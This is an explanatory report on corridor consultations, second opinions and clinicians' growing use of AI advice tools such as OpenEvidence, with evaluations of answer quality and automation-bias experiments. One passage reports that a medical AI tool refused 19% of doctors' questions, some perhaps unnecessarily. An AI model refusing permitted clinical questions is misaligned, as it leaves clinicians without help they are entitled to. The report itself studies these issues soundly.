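A clinician who doesn't look up the answer can ask someone. The quickest way is a corridor or "curbside" consultation, in which a specialist gives an opinion without seeing the patient. It usually takes a few minutes, but the specialist knows only what the asker says about the patient.

*Prospective comparison of curbside versus formal consultations* (2013) tested how much that matters at a Denver hospital. When a doctor asked a hospitalist (a physician who specialises in hospital patients) for informal advice, the hospitalist gave it without opening the patient's record. A few hours later, a second hospitalist, who knew only the question and the patient's identity, examined the patient and read the record. The two then compared their findings in 47 cases.

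The information in the informal request was wrong or incomplete in 24 of the 47 cases. The full consultation changed the patient's care in 28 cases, or 60%. Two competent doctors may differ even with the same facts, so some of these changes would have happened even if the request had been accurate and complete. The 23 cases where the original information was sound give an idea of how many. The full consultation changed care in six of them, and every change was minor. Where the information was faulty, care changed in 22 of 24 cases, and ten of the changes were major.

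In ordinary practice the first hospitalist might have caught some of the mistakes by checking the record. Still, the hospitalists had asked at least three questions in 39 of the 47 conversations, and asking more questions did not make the information more reliable. Their seniority made no difference either.

Few doctors are taught how to ask for advice this way. Gwiazdon and Stead (2026), in *From Hallway Chats to Best Practice*, surveyed internal medicine and infectious disease doctors at an American teaching hospital. Only 90 of 398 replied, and more than 70% of those said they had never had formal teaching on it. The internal medicine doctors said they reviewed the relevant material before asking, but the infectious disease specialists, who get the questions, thought this happened less reliably.

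In an electronic consultation, a GP sends a specialist a written question with the patient's test results and history, and the specialist replies in writing when free. In *Family Physician–to–Hospital Specialist Electronic Consultation and Access to Hospital Care*, Peeters, Reichel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 studies of such services. In the studies that reported medians, specialists typically needed 5 to 15 minutes to answer. The median time until the GP had a reply ranged from one hour to 39 days, so nearly all of the delay was waiting.

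Formal referral takes longer still, because the patient has to wait for an appointment. *Evaluation of an interdisciplinary electronic consultation service* (Peeters, Muris and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,183 electronic consultations at one Dutch hospital. GPs received a reply after a median of one working day. Patients who went on to see a specialist did so a median of 31 days after the GP sent the question.

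Before sending each question, the Dutch GPs had to state whether they would otherwise have referred the patient. They would have referred about two-thirds, but more than half of those patients had no referral to the hospital in the next six months. In about 12% of all cases, a GP who had not planned a referral made one after the advice.

These results suggest that many referrals are requests for an opinion, but GPs' stated intentions are a weak substitute for a control group. In the larger of the two randomised trials that Peeters, Reichel and colleagues found, referrals fell by only about 6% more among doctors with access to electronic consultation than among those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. A drop in referrals also does not show that patients did as well without them.

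Some specialties make second opinions routine. Two radiologists read every mammogram in many European breast-screening programmes. Pathologists often show a difficult slide to a colleague before signing the report. The second reader sees the same evidence as the first, which avoids the main weakness of the corridor consultation but makes shared errors more likely.

Surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists meet in tumour boards to discuss each cancer patient's treatment. If a board meets once a week and cases arise evenly, a patient waits three and a half days on average for the next meeting. That delay matters little for most tumours, but advice from a weekly meeting comes too late for a doctor who has to decide the same night.

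### How often a second opinion changes the diagnosis

The best-known figure comes from *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), a study of 286 patients whose primary care clinicians had referred them to the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. According to Mayo Clinic's *Why second opinions are good for patients*, the final diagnosis was completely different from the original in 21% of cases, a refinement of it in 66% and the same in 12%.

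The error rate of one in five applies to referred patients, not to primary care as a whole, because clinicians refer the patients who puzzle them. If they misdiagnosed 5% of 1,000 patients, and referred 40% of those but only 8% of the rest, they would refer 20 patients with a wrong diagnosis and 76 with a right one. Specialists would then find a wrong diagnosis in 21% of the referred patients, about four times the rate among all 1,000.

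According to Mayo Clinic, the researchers in its study included every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant and an equal number of randomly chosen patients referred by physicians. The result may therefore not reflect the clinic's usual mix of referrals.

The figures are lower when patients themselves ask for another opinion. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a systematic review, cites studies in which the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50 to 57% of cases and changed it in 13 to 15%. These patients are not typical either. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* notes that people mostly seek a second opinion when the first doctor has found no explanation or the treatment has not worked. It puts the rate of new diagnoses at about 10% in general internal medicine and 2 to 60% across specialties.

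Doctors disagree more about treatment than about diagnosis. In one study in the systematic review, second opinions for lung cancer patients differed from the first on diagnosis in 9% of cases and on treatment in 37%. *Impact of Second Opinions in Breast Cancer Diagnostics and Treatment* found some discrepancy in 45% of 470 patients who had not yet started treatment, and a major one in 29%. Discrepancies were about as common when the doctor had asked for the second opinion as when the patient had.

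A changed opinion is not always better. The second doctor usually has more time and more test results, and knows what has already failed, so the later diagnosis is more likely to be right. But when the opinions differ on treatment, both may be defensible. Getting a second opinion also takes time, and *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* lists delayed treatment among the drawbacks.

### Estimates of harm from diagnostic error

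To learn how often diagnosis goes wrong in patients who are never referred, researchers have to look for errors that the clinicians may not have noticed. Both American estimates that Sánchez cites rely on extrapolation.

The figure of 12 million outpatients comes from Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014), who combined the error rates from three earlier studies and applied the result to all American adults who visit outpatient clinics. In one study, a computer picked out patients who had come back unexpectedly after a primary care visit, and physicians read their records for missed diagnoses. The other two looked for missed signs of colorectal and lung cancer. The physicians who judged the records knew what had happened later, and warning signs look much plainer in hindsight. On the other hand, a records search like this misses any patient who went to a different clinic.

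Newman-Toker and colleagues (2023) produced the other estimate, of 795,000 deaths and permanent disabilities. For each of 15 dangerous diseases, such as stroke and sepsis, they multiplied the number of new cases by the share that doctors miss, and then by the share of those misses that end in serious harm. They then scaled up the total to cover other dangerous diseases. Their plausible range is 598,000 to just over a million.

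Each step depends on studies from particular hospitals and years, and an error in one multiplies through the rest. It is also hard to say how many of these patients a prompt diagnosis would have saved, because strokes and sepsis kill some people even when doctors recognise the condition at once. Even if the total is right, it does not show how much harm better advice could prevent, because a second opinion would not help some patients, such as those harmed by a lost test result or a late appointment.

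### Differences between specialties

GPs and emergency physicians see patients whose symptoms don't yet point to a particular disease. Specialists also find such patients hard to diagnose. *Generalist-to-specialist diagnostic consultations in a tertiary hospital* examined why some consultations fell short of the study's criteria. Symptoms that were still too vague accounted for 41 of 123 cases, and poorly chosen or poorly interpreted tests for 39.

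GPs can often wait to see how a problem develops by asking the patient to come back in a week. An emergency physician has to decide within hours whether to admit the patient or send them home. But emergency physicians usually have colleagues nearby, and the Los Angeles physicians spent 16% of their shifts talking to other staff. A GP may have no colleague in the room and have to wait one working day to reach a specialist.

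Radiologists and pathologists work mainly from images that a colleague or a computer can examine without meeting the patient. Infectious disease specialists spend much of their time reading and writing. Holmgren and colleagues found that they spent 8.4 hours in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, compared with 7.3 in primary care and 2.5 in anaesthesiology. Advice that takes four minutes to find is of little use to an anaesthetist during an operation.

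The Dutch figures show no clean divide between medical and surgical specialties in how well written advice works, even though surgical specialties often require someone to examine the patient. Electronic consultation replaced a planned referral in 49% of urology cases, the highest share of the six departments, and in 33% of paediatric cases, the lowest. General surgery, orthopaedics, neurology and lung medicine all fell between 34 and 37%. GPs' questions did vary by specialty, as they asked neurologists most often about drugs and lung specialists most often about tests.

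Doctors also differ in how well they tolerate uncertainty. Lawton and colleagues (2019) gave 90 doctors in three English emergency departments written cases and a questionnaire about their reactions to uncertainty. More experienced doctors were more at ease with uncertainty and made less cautious decisions, meaning fewer extra tests and admissions. Their greater ease explained about a quarter of the link between experience and caution. Knowledge could explain much of the rest, since a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with chest pain has less to be uncertain about. The same doctors might decide differently with real patients, who could sue them.

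This kind of caution leads doctors to seek advice. A junior doctor who can't bear to send a patient home with a 2% risk will order a scan, ring a senior colleague or consult whatever else is available.

### The appeal of an instant adviser

Software that answers in seconds removes the barrier of time, which these studies document best. It takes much less than the 90 seconds that clinicians are said to allow for a search. It also addresses their doubt that an answer exists, because it always returns something, though what it returns may be wrong.

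The value of having advice available at any hour is partly inferred. Specialists clearly take time to reply, but the Denver study accepted consultations only between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays, and the Sydney observers worked only day shifts. Help is presumably scarcer at night, though neither study measured this.

The appeal of privacy and freedom from embarrassment is also an inference. Doctors have a reason not to phone a specialist if they suspect the specialist will think the question lazy, and Gwiazdon and Stead's survey suggests that some specialists do think so. Doctors don't risk that judgement when they ask a computer. But trainees made 33 of the 47 requests in Denver, so embarrassment evidently doesn't stop all of them from asking.

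A question typed into a language model also has the same weakness as a corridor consultation. If half of the doctors in Denver gave a colleague wrong or incomplete information, they would probably give it to a model as well, and a model without access to the record could not find the mistake by examining the patient.

Checking the answer then uses up the time the doctor was short of. If the Lisbon doctors got ten instant answers a day and checked each with a four-minute search, they would spend the same 40 minutes as if they had looked everything up themselves. AHRQ points out that organisations often introduce AI to lighten clinicians' mental load, and that clinicians may review its output less carefully to get that benefit.

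## Who asks AI for advice, from surveys and usage records

The largest record of doctors consulting software of this kind comes from OpenEvidence, an American company whose app answers clinical questions. A doctor types a question in ordinary language, the software finds medical papers on the subject, and a large language model writes a summary with links to them. This takes about five seconds, according to *Have a thorny medical question?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by the Miami Herald. The app is free for American doctors, who sometimes see adverts, many from drug companies, while they wait.

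Many doctors began using the app without their employers' knowledge. Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, learned in 2025 that a third of the group's 9,000 doctors used it regularly. When a patient with puzzling symptoms arrived during one Mount Sinai emergency physician's night shift, three junior colleagues were consulting the app within seconds. In March 2026 Mount Sinai announced a link to the app from patients' electronic records, but the app still cannot access the data in those records.

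### What clinicians ask OpenEvidence

On 15 October 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an analysis of the app's usage records by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. It covers about 271 million questions from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that time. About three-quarters of the clinicians in the study were therefore active in its final month. In *OpenEvidence* (2026), the Swiss physician Jeannot adds that 90% of users returned from one month to the next.

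The average active user also asked more questions over time, going from 18 a month to almost 40, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026), an Austrian account of the study. Physicians averaged 37.1 questions in each month they used the app. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who also diagnose and treat patients, averaged 44.5.

A physician who asks 37 questions a month and works 20 days asks just under two a day. The Lisbon study of doctors' questions implied that a Portuguese family doctor has about ten a day. If American doctors have as many, even regular users ask the app fewer than a fifth of them.

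The researchers used a language model to sort 38.8 million of the questions by purpose. Of these, 51.9% were about clinical decisions, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. Requests for drug information made up 14.1%. The 51.9% comes from the finished analysis. In May, while still working through the data, Jena had said in the press that about 60% of searches were about clinical decisions.

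The small share for diagnosis is surprising, because in studies from before language models, about a quarter of clinicians' questions concerned the possible cause of a symptom or test result. The categories don't match exactly, and doctors may also be taking diagnostic questions to other software. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, told Spichak (*Generalist Versus Specialist*, 2026) that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, one app's records understate how often doctors ask AI for a diagnosis.

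Use of the app, which summarises papers, was above average in cancer and blood medicine, internal medicine and family medicine. It was much lower in eye surgery, orthopaedics and radiology, where more of the work is procedures or reading images. Summaries of papers give a radiologist little help with a doubtful scan.

Younger doctors used it most. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives the study's use ratios, which divide a group's share of use by its share of the workforce. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows, who are still in specialist training. If recent graduates made up 20% of physicians, a ratio of 2.54 would mean they accounted for about half of physicians' use.

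Patel and colleagues suggest that younger doctors are more familiar with digital tools and may be learning in new ways. Younger doctors may also have more questions. In the Lisbon study, doctors with less than ten years' experience asked three-quarters of the questions about general medical knowledge.

A much smaller survey found no clear difference by experience. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* describes 54 clinicians at one American academic hospital in 2025, of whom 36 used AI at work. Among those in their first six years of practice, 25 of 36 used it, compared with 11 of the 18 with more experience. That gap could easily be chance, but the survey was probably too small to detect a real difference. It also recorded only whether people used AI, not how often.

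### Questions outside the doctor's own specialty

Nonalgorithmic and Jeannot report that between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the asker's field, depending on the specialty. The share was highest in emergency medicine. Jena said one of the study's two main findings was that physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

Advice on these questions is the most useful but also the hardest to check. A cardiologist will probably notice if the recommended dose of a heart drug is ten times too high, but may miss the same mistake with an epilepsy drug. Jeannot draws the same conclusion and warns that these questions raise the risk of automation bias.

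The size of the effect depends on how much worse doctors are at checking answers outside their field, which the study did not measure. In an invented example, an app gets 5% of its answers wrong, and doctors catch 80% of its errors in their own field but only 30% elsewhere. They would miss about 1.9 errors per 100 questions if 35% of their questions were outside their field, and about 3.2 if 88% were.

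The range probably exaggerates how often doctors need help outside their expertise. Emergency physicians treat heart attacks, seizures and broken hips every week, yet a question about any of these could count as cardiology, neurology or orthopaedics. A high share in emergency medicine may partly reflect how broad the job is. A psychiatrist's question about a kidney drug is a clearer example of a doctor needing outside expertise, but a single percentage for each specialty doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of question.

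### What usage records leave out

The study did not assess whether the app's answers were right, whether clinicians followed them or whether patients did better as a result. It therefore can't show how common automation bias is among the app's users. It also can't identify negative consultations, because a typed question seldom reveals what the doctor already thought. A doctor who asks about the dose of a blood thinner may have already decided to prescribe it or may just be starting to consider it.

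Heavy use of an AI app doesn't necessarily mean heavy reliance on it. A doctor who asks 40 questions a month and checks every answer may rely on the app less than one who asks five and checks none.

Jeannot notes that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the JAMA Network, which published the study, licenses content to the company. Researchers at Harvard and a Boston hospital led the work with federal funding. These commercial ties matter less for counting questions than they would for judging the answers, but the company has an interest in showing rapid growth.

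Jeannot summarises an editorial in the same journal in which Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross warned that a reference does not guarantee that the software interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient. They also asked whether ready-made summaries help young doctors learn or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning.

### What doctors report about their own use

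Surveys cover doctors who use other products or none. For its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, the American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 American physicians in January and February 2026. Half had practiced for 20 years or more. Only 1,342 of the 1,692 answered the question about which uses of AI they had adopted at work.

In the 2026 survey, 72% of physicians named at least one use of AI, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The rise is large, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2026 survey offered a longer list of uses and counted some incomplete responses. The most quoted figure is 81%, which the survey report describes as "awareness or use" because it includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The association's article *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* treats the 81% as use, and so does Spichak.

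The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, three times the share in 2024. Drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes was second, at 30%. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis, up from 12%.

Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) gives a much higher figure than the AMA survey, in which no single use came near two-thirds. Use may have grown between the survey and the article's publication in May, and some physicians who ask a chatbot about treatment may not think they have brought it into their practice. A 2025 survey of 1,000 physicians by Offcall, a career information service for doctors, found that 45% used OpenEvidence.

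Doctors in other countries have had a different choice of tools. OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union in spring 2026, so doctors in Germany and Austria can no longer use it. In Britain, Blease and colleagues surveyed 1,006 GPs in 2024, and 20% said they used generative AI tools in their clinical work. Of the users who gave details, 28% said they used the tools to suggest possible diagnoses. The survey is too old to show how many British GPs use AI now, but it suggests that some were already asking for diagnostic advice in 2024.

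In the AMA survey of American physicians, 76% said that AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. About three in four expected it to help with efficiency, and about as many expected it to help them diagnose. Patient privacy was the only area where more physicians expected harm than benefit.

Eighty-eight per cent of the physicians were also at least mildly concerned about skill loss. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about their colleagues and 28% about themselves. Trainees may well be at greater risk because they are still learning. But physicians are one another's colleagues, so the gap between 40% and 28% suggests that some underestimate their own risk or overestimate their colleagues'. Concern about their own skills was higher among physicians with less than ten years in practice (35%) than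 among those with more than 30 (21%).

A brain-imaging experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes shows one way that skills might fade. Scarampi, Sachdeva and colleagues at University College London showed sets of pictures to 36 young adults, then told them to remember a set for a test, forget it, or expect a reminder at the test. A computer model trained to tell remembering from forgetting in the scans classified 76% of the cases with a promised reminder as forgetting. A doctor who has stopped remembering something has less knowledge to check an answer against, but the experiment tested short-term memory for pictures, so it provides little evidence about years of medical practice.

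### How good the answers are

Two evaluations from June 2026 compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose language models and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers at the New York hospital group NYU Langone and the University of Texas at Austin published the first in Nature Medicine. That evaluation also included UpToDate Expert AI, a language-model version of a long-established medical reference. The scores below come from Dennstädt's heise article *Medicine*.

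| System | Exam questions (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Doctors' real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two tests have known weaknesses. General models may have been trained on the exam questions and their answers. In this evaluation, a panel of three AI models scored the HealthBench answers against criteria written by physicians, and AI judges may give higher scores to answers like their own.

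The third test is more convincing. It used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone had put to the hospital's own version of GPT. Twelve physicians scored the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. All three general models did better than both medical tools, which scored about the same as the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results (3.27). The general models also did better on most individual questions, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety between the systems, though their written comments often mentioned safety-related omissions in OpenEvidence's answers.

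OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It claimed the researchers had asked to use its software in a competing product, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the study, stood by the results and said the team had disclosed its interests as the rules required. Rodman, who was not involved, told Spichak that the comparison on doctors' real questions was among the most compelling parts of the study.

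The second evaluation, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June. 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, two of which were newer than the versions in the NYU study.

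For each system, Feng and colleagues subtracted the share of comparisons it lost from the share it won. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored plus 24.7 percentage points, Claude minus 1.5, Gemini minus 2.1 and GPT minus 21.1. OpenEvidence also came first on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and the quality of its sources. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence in 45% of comparisons and GPT in about 15%, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. Counting only answers that a physician had called "much better" reduced OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy to 9.6 points.

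One of these researchers, Jena, was also an author of the JAMA study. None of them worked for OpenEvidence, but the company helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of the 149 already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured its answers more strongly than the others did. Among physicians without accounts, the tool still led by 22.6 points on accuracy, so familiarity doesn't explain the whole result.

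A preference is also weak evidence of accuracy. The median physician took 127 seconds to read two answers and compare them in five ways. That leaves almost no time to look anything up, so a plausible error could easily have passed as correct. When two physicians rated the same pair, they agreed only modestly more than expected by chance. Longer answers tended to win, and GPT's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

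The two evaluations most likely conflict because their questions came from different sources. Each used questions that doctors had originally put to one kind of tool, and that kind of tool won. Doctors may go to OpenEvidence when they want a reference and to a general model when they want help with a complicated case, as Rodman does. Both results could be correct for their own questions. The scoring also differed, since the NYU physicians marked each answer separately while Feng's chose between two.

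Feng and colleagues' data also cast doubt on the use of AI judges. When the three general models repeated the physicians' comparisons, they mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best but ranked the others very differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

Both evaluations compare systems with their rivals, so neither measures how often a doctor will get a wrong answer. More direct estimates vary with the difficulty of the questions. For *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence standard questions about ten common conditions and rated about 88% of its answers completely or almost entirely accurate. Its answers fitted treatment guidelines better for searches from the United States than for those from elsewhere. On harder questions, an unpublished study from December 2025 found that the app was right less than 45% of the time,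 according to an NBC News report relayed by Boing Boing.

A tool can decline a question when it lacks a good answer, but the leading models rarely do. In the NYU study, the general models refused 1 to 3% of doctors' real questions, while UpToDate refused 19%. These rates don't show how many of the answers were guesses. Refusals slow doctors down, and some of UpToDate's may have been unnecessary. But when a tool answers nearly every question, doctors can't take an answer as a sign that the evidence is good.

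Both June evaluations tested earlier versions of OpenEvidence's software. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, reports that the company released three new models in September, one of which scored 100% on the exam questions where the NYU researchers had measured 89.6%. Unlike exam questions, however, many of the treatment questions that doctors ask the app have no single agreed answer.

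Links to sources should make the app's answers easier to check, if the sources exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 references the app gave in answer to 150 questions. They confirmed no invented references and found three with attribution errors. They did not test whether the references supported the app's answers, which is what a doctor needs to know. At 30 seconds each, checking the references for one answer, about 33 on average, would take a doctor more than 16 minutes, longer than the average GP visit.

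## Image-reading experiments and the role of expertise

Many researchers plant errors in an AI's advice to see how doctors respond. Medical images suit these experiments because every participant can read the same scans and experts can agree on the right answers beforehand.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI that they believed was a real new product. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw the AI's suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, and then chose their own. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, 3 is uncertain, and 4 and 5 point towards cancer.

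The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The figures for experience come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
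|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | Nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look worse than it was, which in practice could lead to needless tests for healthy women. Readers got faster as the experiment went on, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), though practice alone could explain that. The result for very experienced radiologists comes from only 60 readings, 12 by each of five people.

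### What the fall in accuracy measures

In the table, inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with right ones. That gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, because Dratsch and colleagues did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced group would have scored 50% alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 30.

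The results also show underreliance, since all three groups of radiologists rejected nearly a fifth or more of the correct suggestions they received on the mammograms.

The ten right suggestions at the start probably made the radiologists more willing to follow the later ones. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the inexperienced group rated the system's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two. Ten right answers in a row are weak evidence of high accuracy, since a system that is wrong a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of giving them. But a radiologist with five months' experience may do well to follow a system that is right 70% of the time, so some of the errors in the experiment could have come from reasonable trust.

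Sánchez notes that the error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, but this depends on the kind of error. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review of software tested on real screening mammograms, reports a proportion of false positives from 11% to 72%, depending on how readily the software flags a scan. The proportion of missed cancers was only 0.02% to 0.12%, partly because few women at screening have cancer.

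If the rates in the table held, inexperienced radiologists would classify 62% of mammograms correctly with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. But the rates might not hold, since radiologists who see errors less often may be more likely to follow them.

A smaller experiment, described by Sánchez, did measure unaided reading. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that the readers looked at these cases less often and more briefly. These were omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulator. The experiment was small, and its cases included many more AI errors than ordinary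 screening would.

### Why the size of the effect varies

Newer experiments have found anything from a large loss of accuracy after wrong advice to almost none.

For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), Rainey, Bond and colleagues showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also report on them. Each participant judged three of 21 examinations, first unaided, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI was real and had done well in the laboratory, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. It gave one wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

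When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points from their first answers and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The participants' first answers to a yes-or-no question were right only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Many read the X-rays on their phones. The AI also never gave them a run of correct answers that might have built their trust, and their average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 5.

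Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents with 15 invented breast cases. The cases described the scans in words, so the residents did not read any images. Each case came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and about half of the estimates were wrong, typically by around 40 points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a repeat scan, 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents in their fourth and fifth years chose correctly about 90% of the time with either kind of estimate.

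In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues had 223 dermatologists judge 24 skin lesions by placing a slider on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers had told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 lesions.

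The dermatologists rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI's. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they gave it up in 82 of 569 cases (14%). Those 82 negative consultations were 1.5% of all cases, well below the 6 to 11% in the older studies that Goddard reviewed. The dermatologists' overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, although copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

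| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | What researchers compared wrong advice with | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Right advice | 37 to 60 points |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | About half | Right advice | 32 points (early residents), 1 point (advanced) |
| Rainey and colleagues | 43% | Readers' own first answers | 10 points (students), 4 points (qualified) |
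| Küper and colleagues | 21% | Readers' own first answers | 7 points |

Much of the variation comes from what each study compares. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study were correct in 70% of cases after right advice and 44% after wrong advice. Comparing only accuracy after right and wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, would have given a fall of 27 points. But before they saw the AI's answers, the dermatologists had already scored 16 points lower on the lesions it got wrong. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by only seven points, and right advice raised it by three.

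The timing of the AI's answer probably mattered as well. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the mammography experiment showed radiologists the suggestion before they chose a category.

The answer format also matters. A dermatologist could account for the AI's suggestion by moving a slider a few points, often without changing the diagnosis, whereas a radiologist choosing a BI-RADS category either adopts the suggestion or rejects it.

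Finally, some wrong advice is easier to catch. The advanced residents in the breast study had a written description of each scan, so they could check the AI's percentage against what they knew about such findings. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was five out of five when the estimate was right and one when it was wrong. Early residents' median confidence dropped only from four to three.

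### Years in practice and skill at the task

Task expertise, or skill at a particular task, is different from seniority. A physician with 30 years in internal medicine may have read few X-rays since training. Many experiments can't separate the effects of expertise from those of seniority. The advanced residents in the breast study had spent more years in training and had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, so either could have protected them.

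Gaube and colleagues, in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave chest X-rays and written diagnostic advice, all of it correct, to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The radiologists had 2.2 times the other doctors' odds of reaching the right diagnosis, after adjusting for years of experience. Years of experience made no detectable difference after adjusting for specialty.

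Some of the X-rays also had marks showing where the problem was. The marks raised the accuracy of the doctors who weren't radiologists by 5.7 points, to about the radiologists' level. Radiologists gained 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. They were already doing well and had little room to improve, but they did benefit from the marks on the hardest X-ray.

More senior dermatologists were slightly less willing to follow the AI, but they weren't noticeably better at the task. Those with more than five years' experience were right 64.1% of the time unaided, compared with 63.5% for the rest. Most of these dermatologists were less accurate than the AI, so they trusted it too little.

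Task expertise does seem to protect against false alarms that an expert can recognise as mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. Some of the AI's false alarms marked harmless variants, such as an artery that splits and rejoins. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with its false alarms. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

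The very experienced radiologists in the mammography study were not immune in this way. This may be because an expert can identify a harmless variant and dismiss it, whereas choosing between two neighbouring BI-RADS categories is a matter of judgement. Each study included so few experts that chance could also explain part of the difference.

### Who gains and who loses

In theory, the doctors who gain most from correct advice may also lose most from incorrect advice. In Rainey and colleagues' experiment, students gained 13.0 points when the AI was right, and qualified radiographers gained 14.7. When it was wrong, students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3. Because the two groups gained about equally, the students' disadvantage in this experiment came almost entirely from their larger losses when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the AI would help students on average only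 if it were right in more than about 42% of cases, compared with about 23% for qualified radiographers.

Emergency doctors often have to read an X-ray before a radiologist does, especially at night. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca tested 231 doctors from Turkish emergency departments on 20 chest X-rays in April 2026. Ten showed a pneumothorax, or air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and five of those were subtle. The doctors said whether they saw a pneumothorax, then viewed the same image with the output of an AI that one Turkish hospital already uses, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

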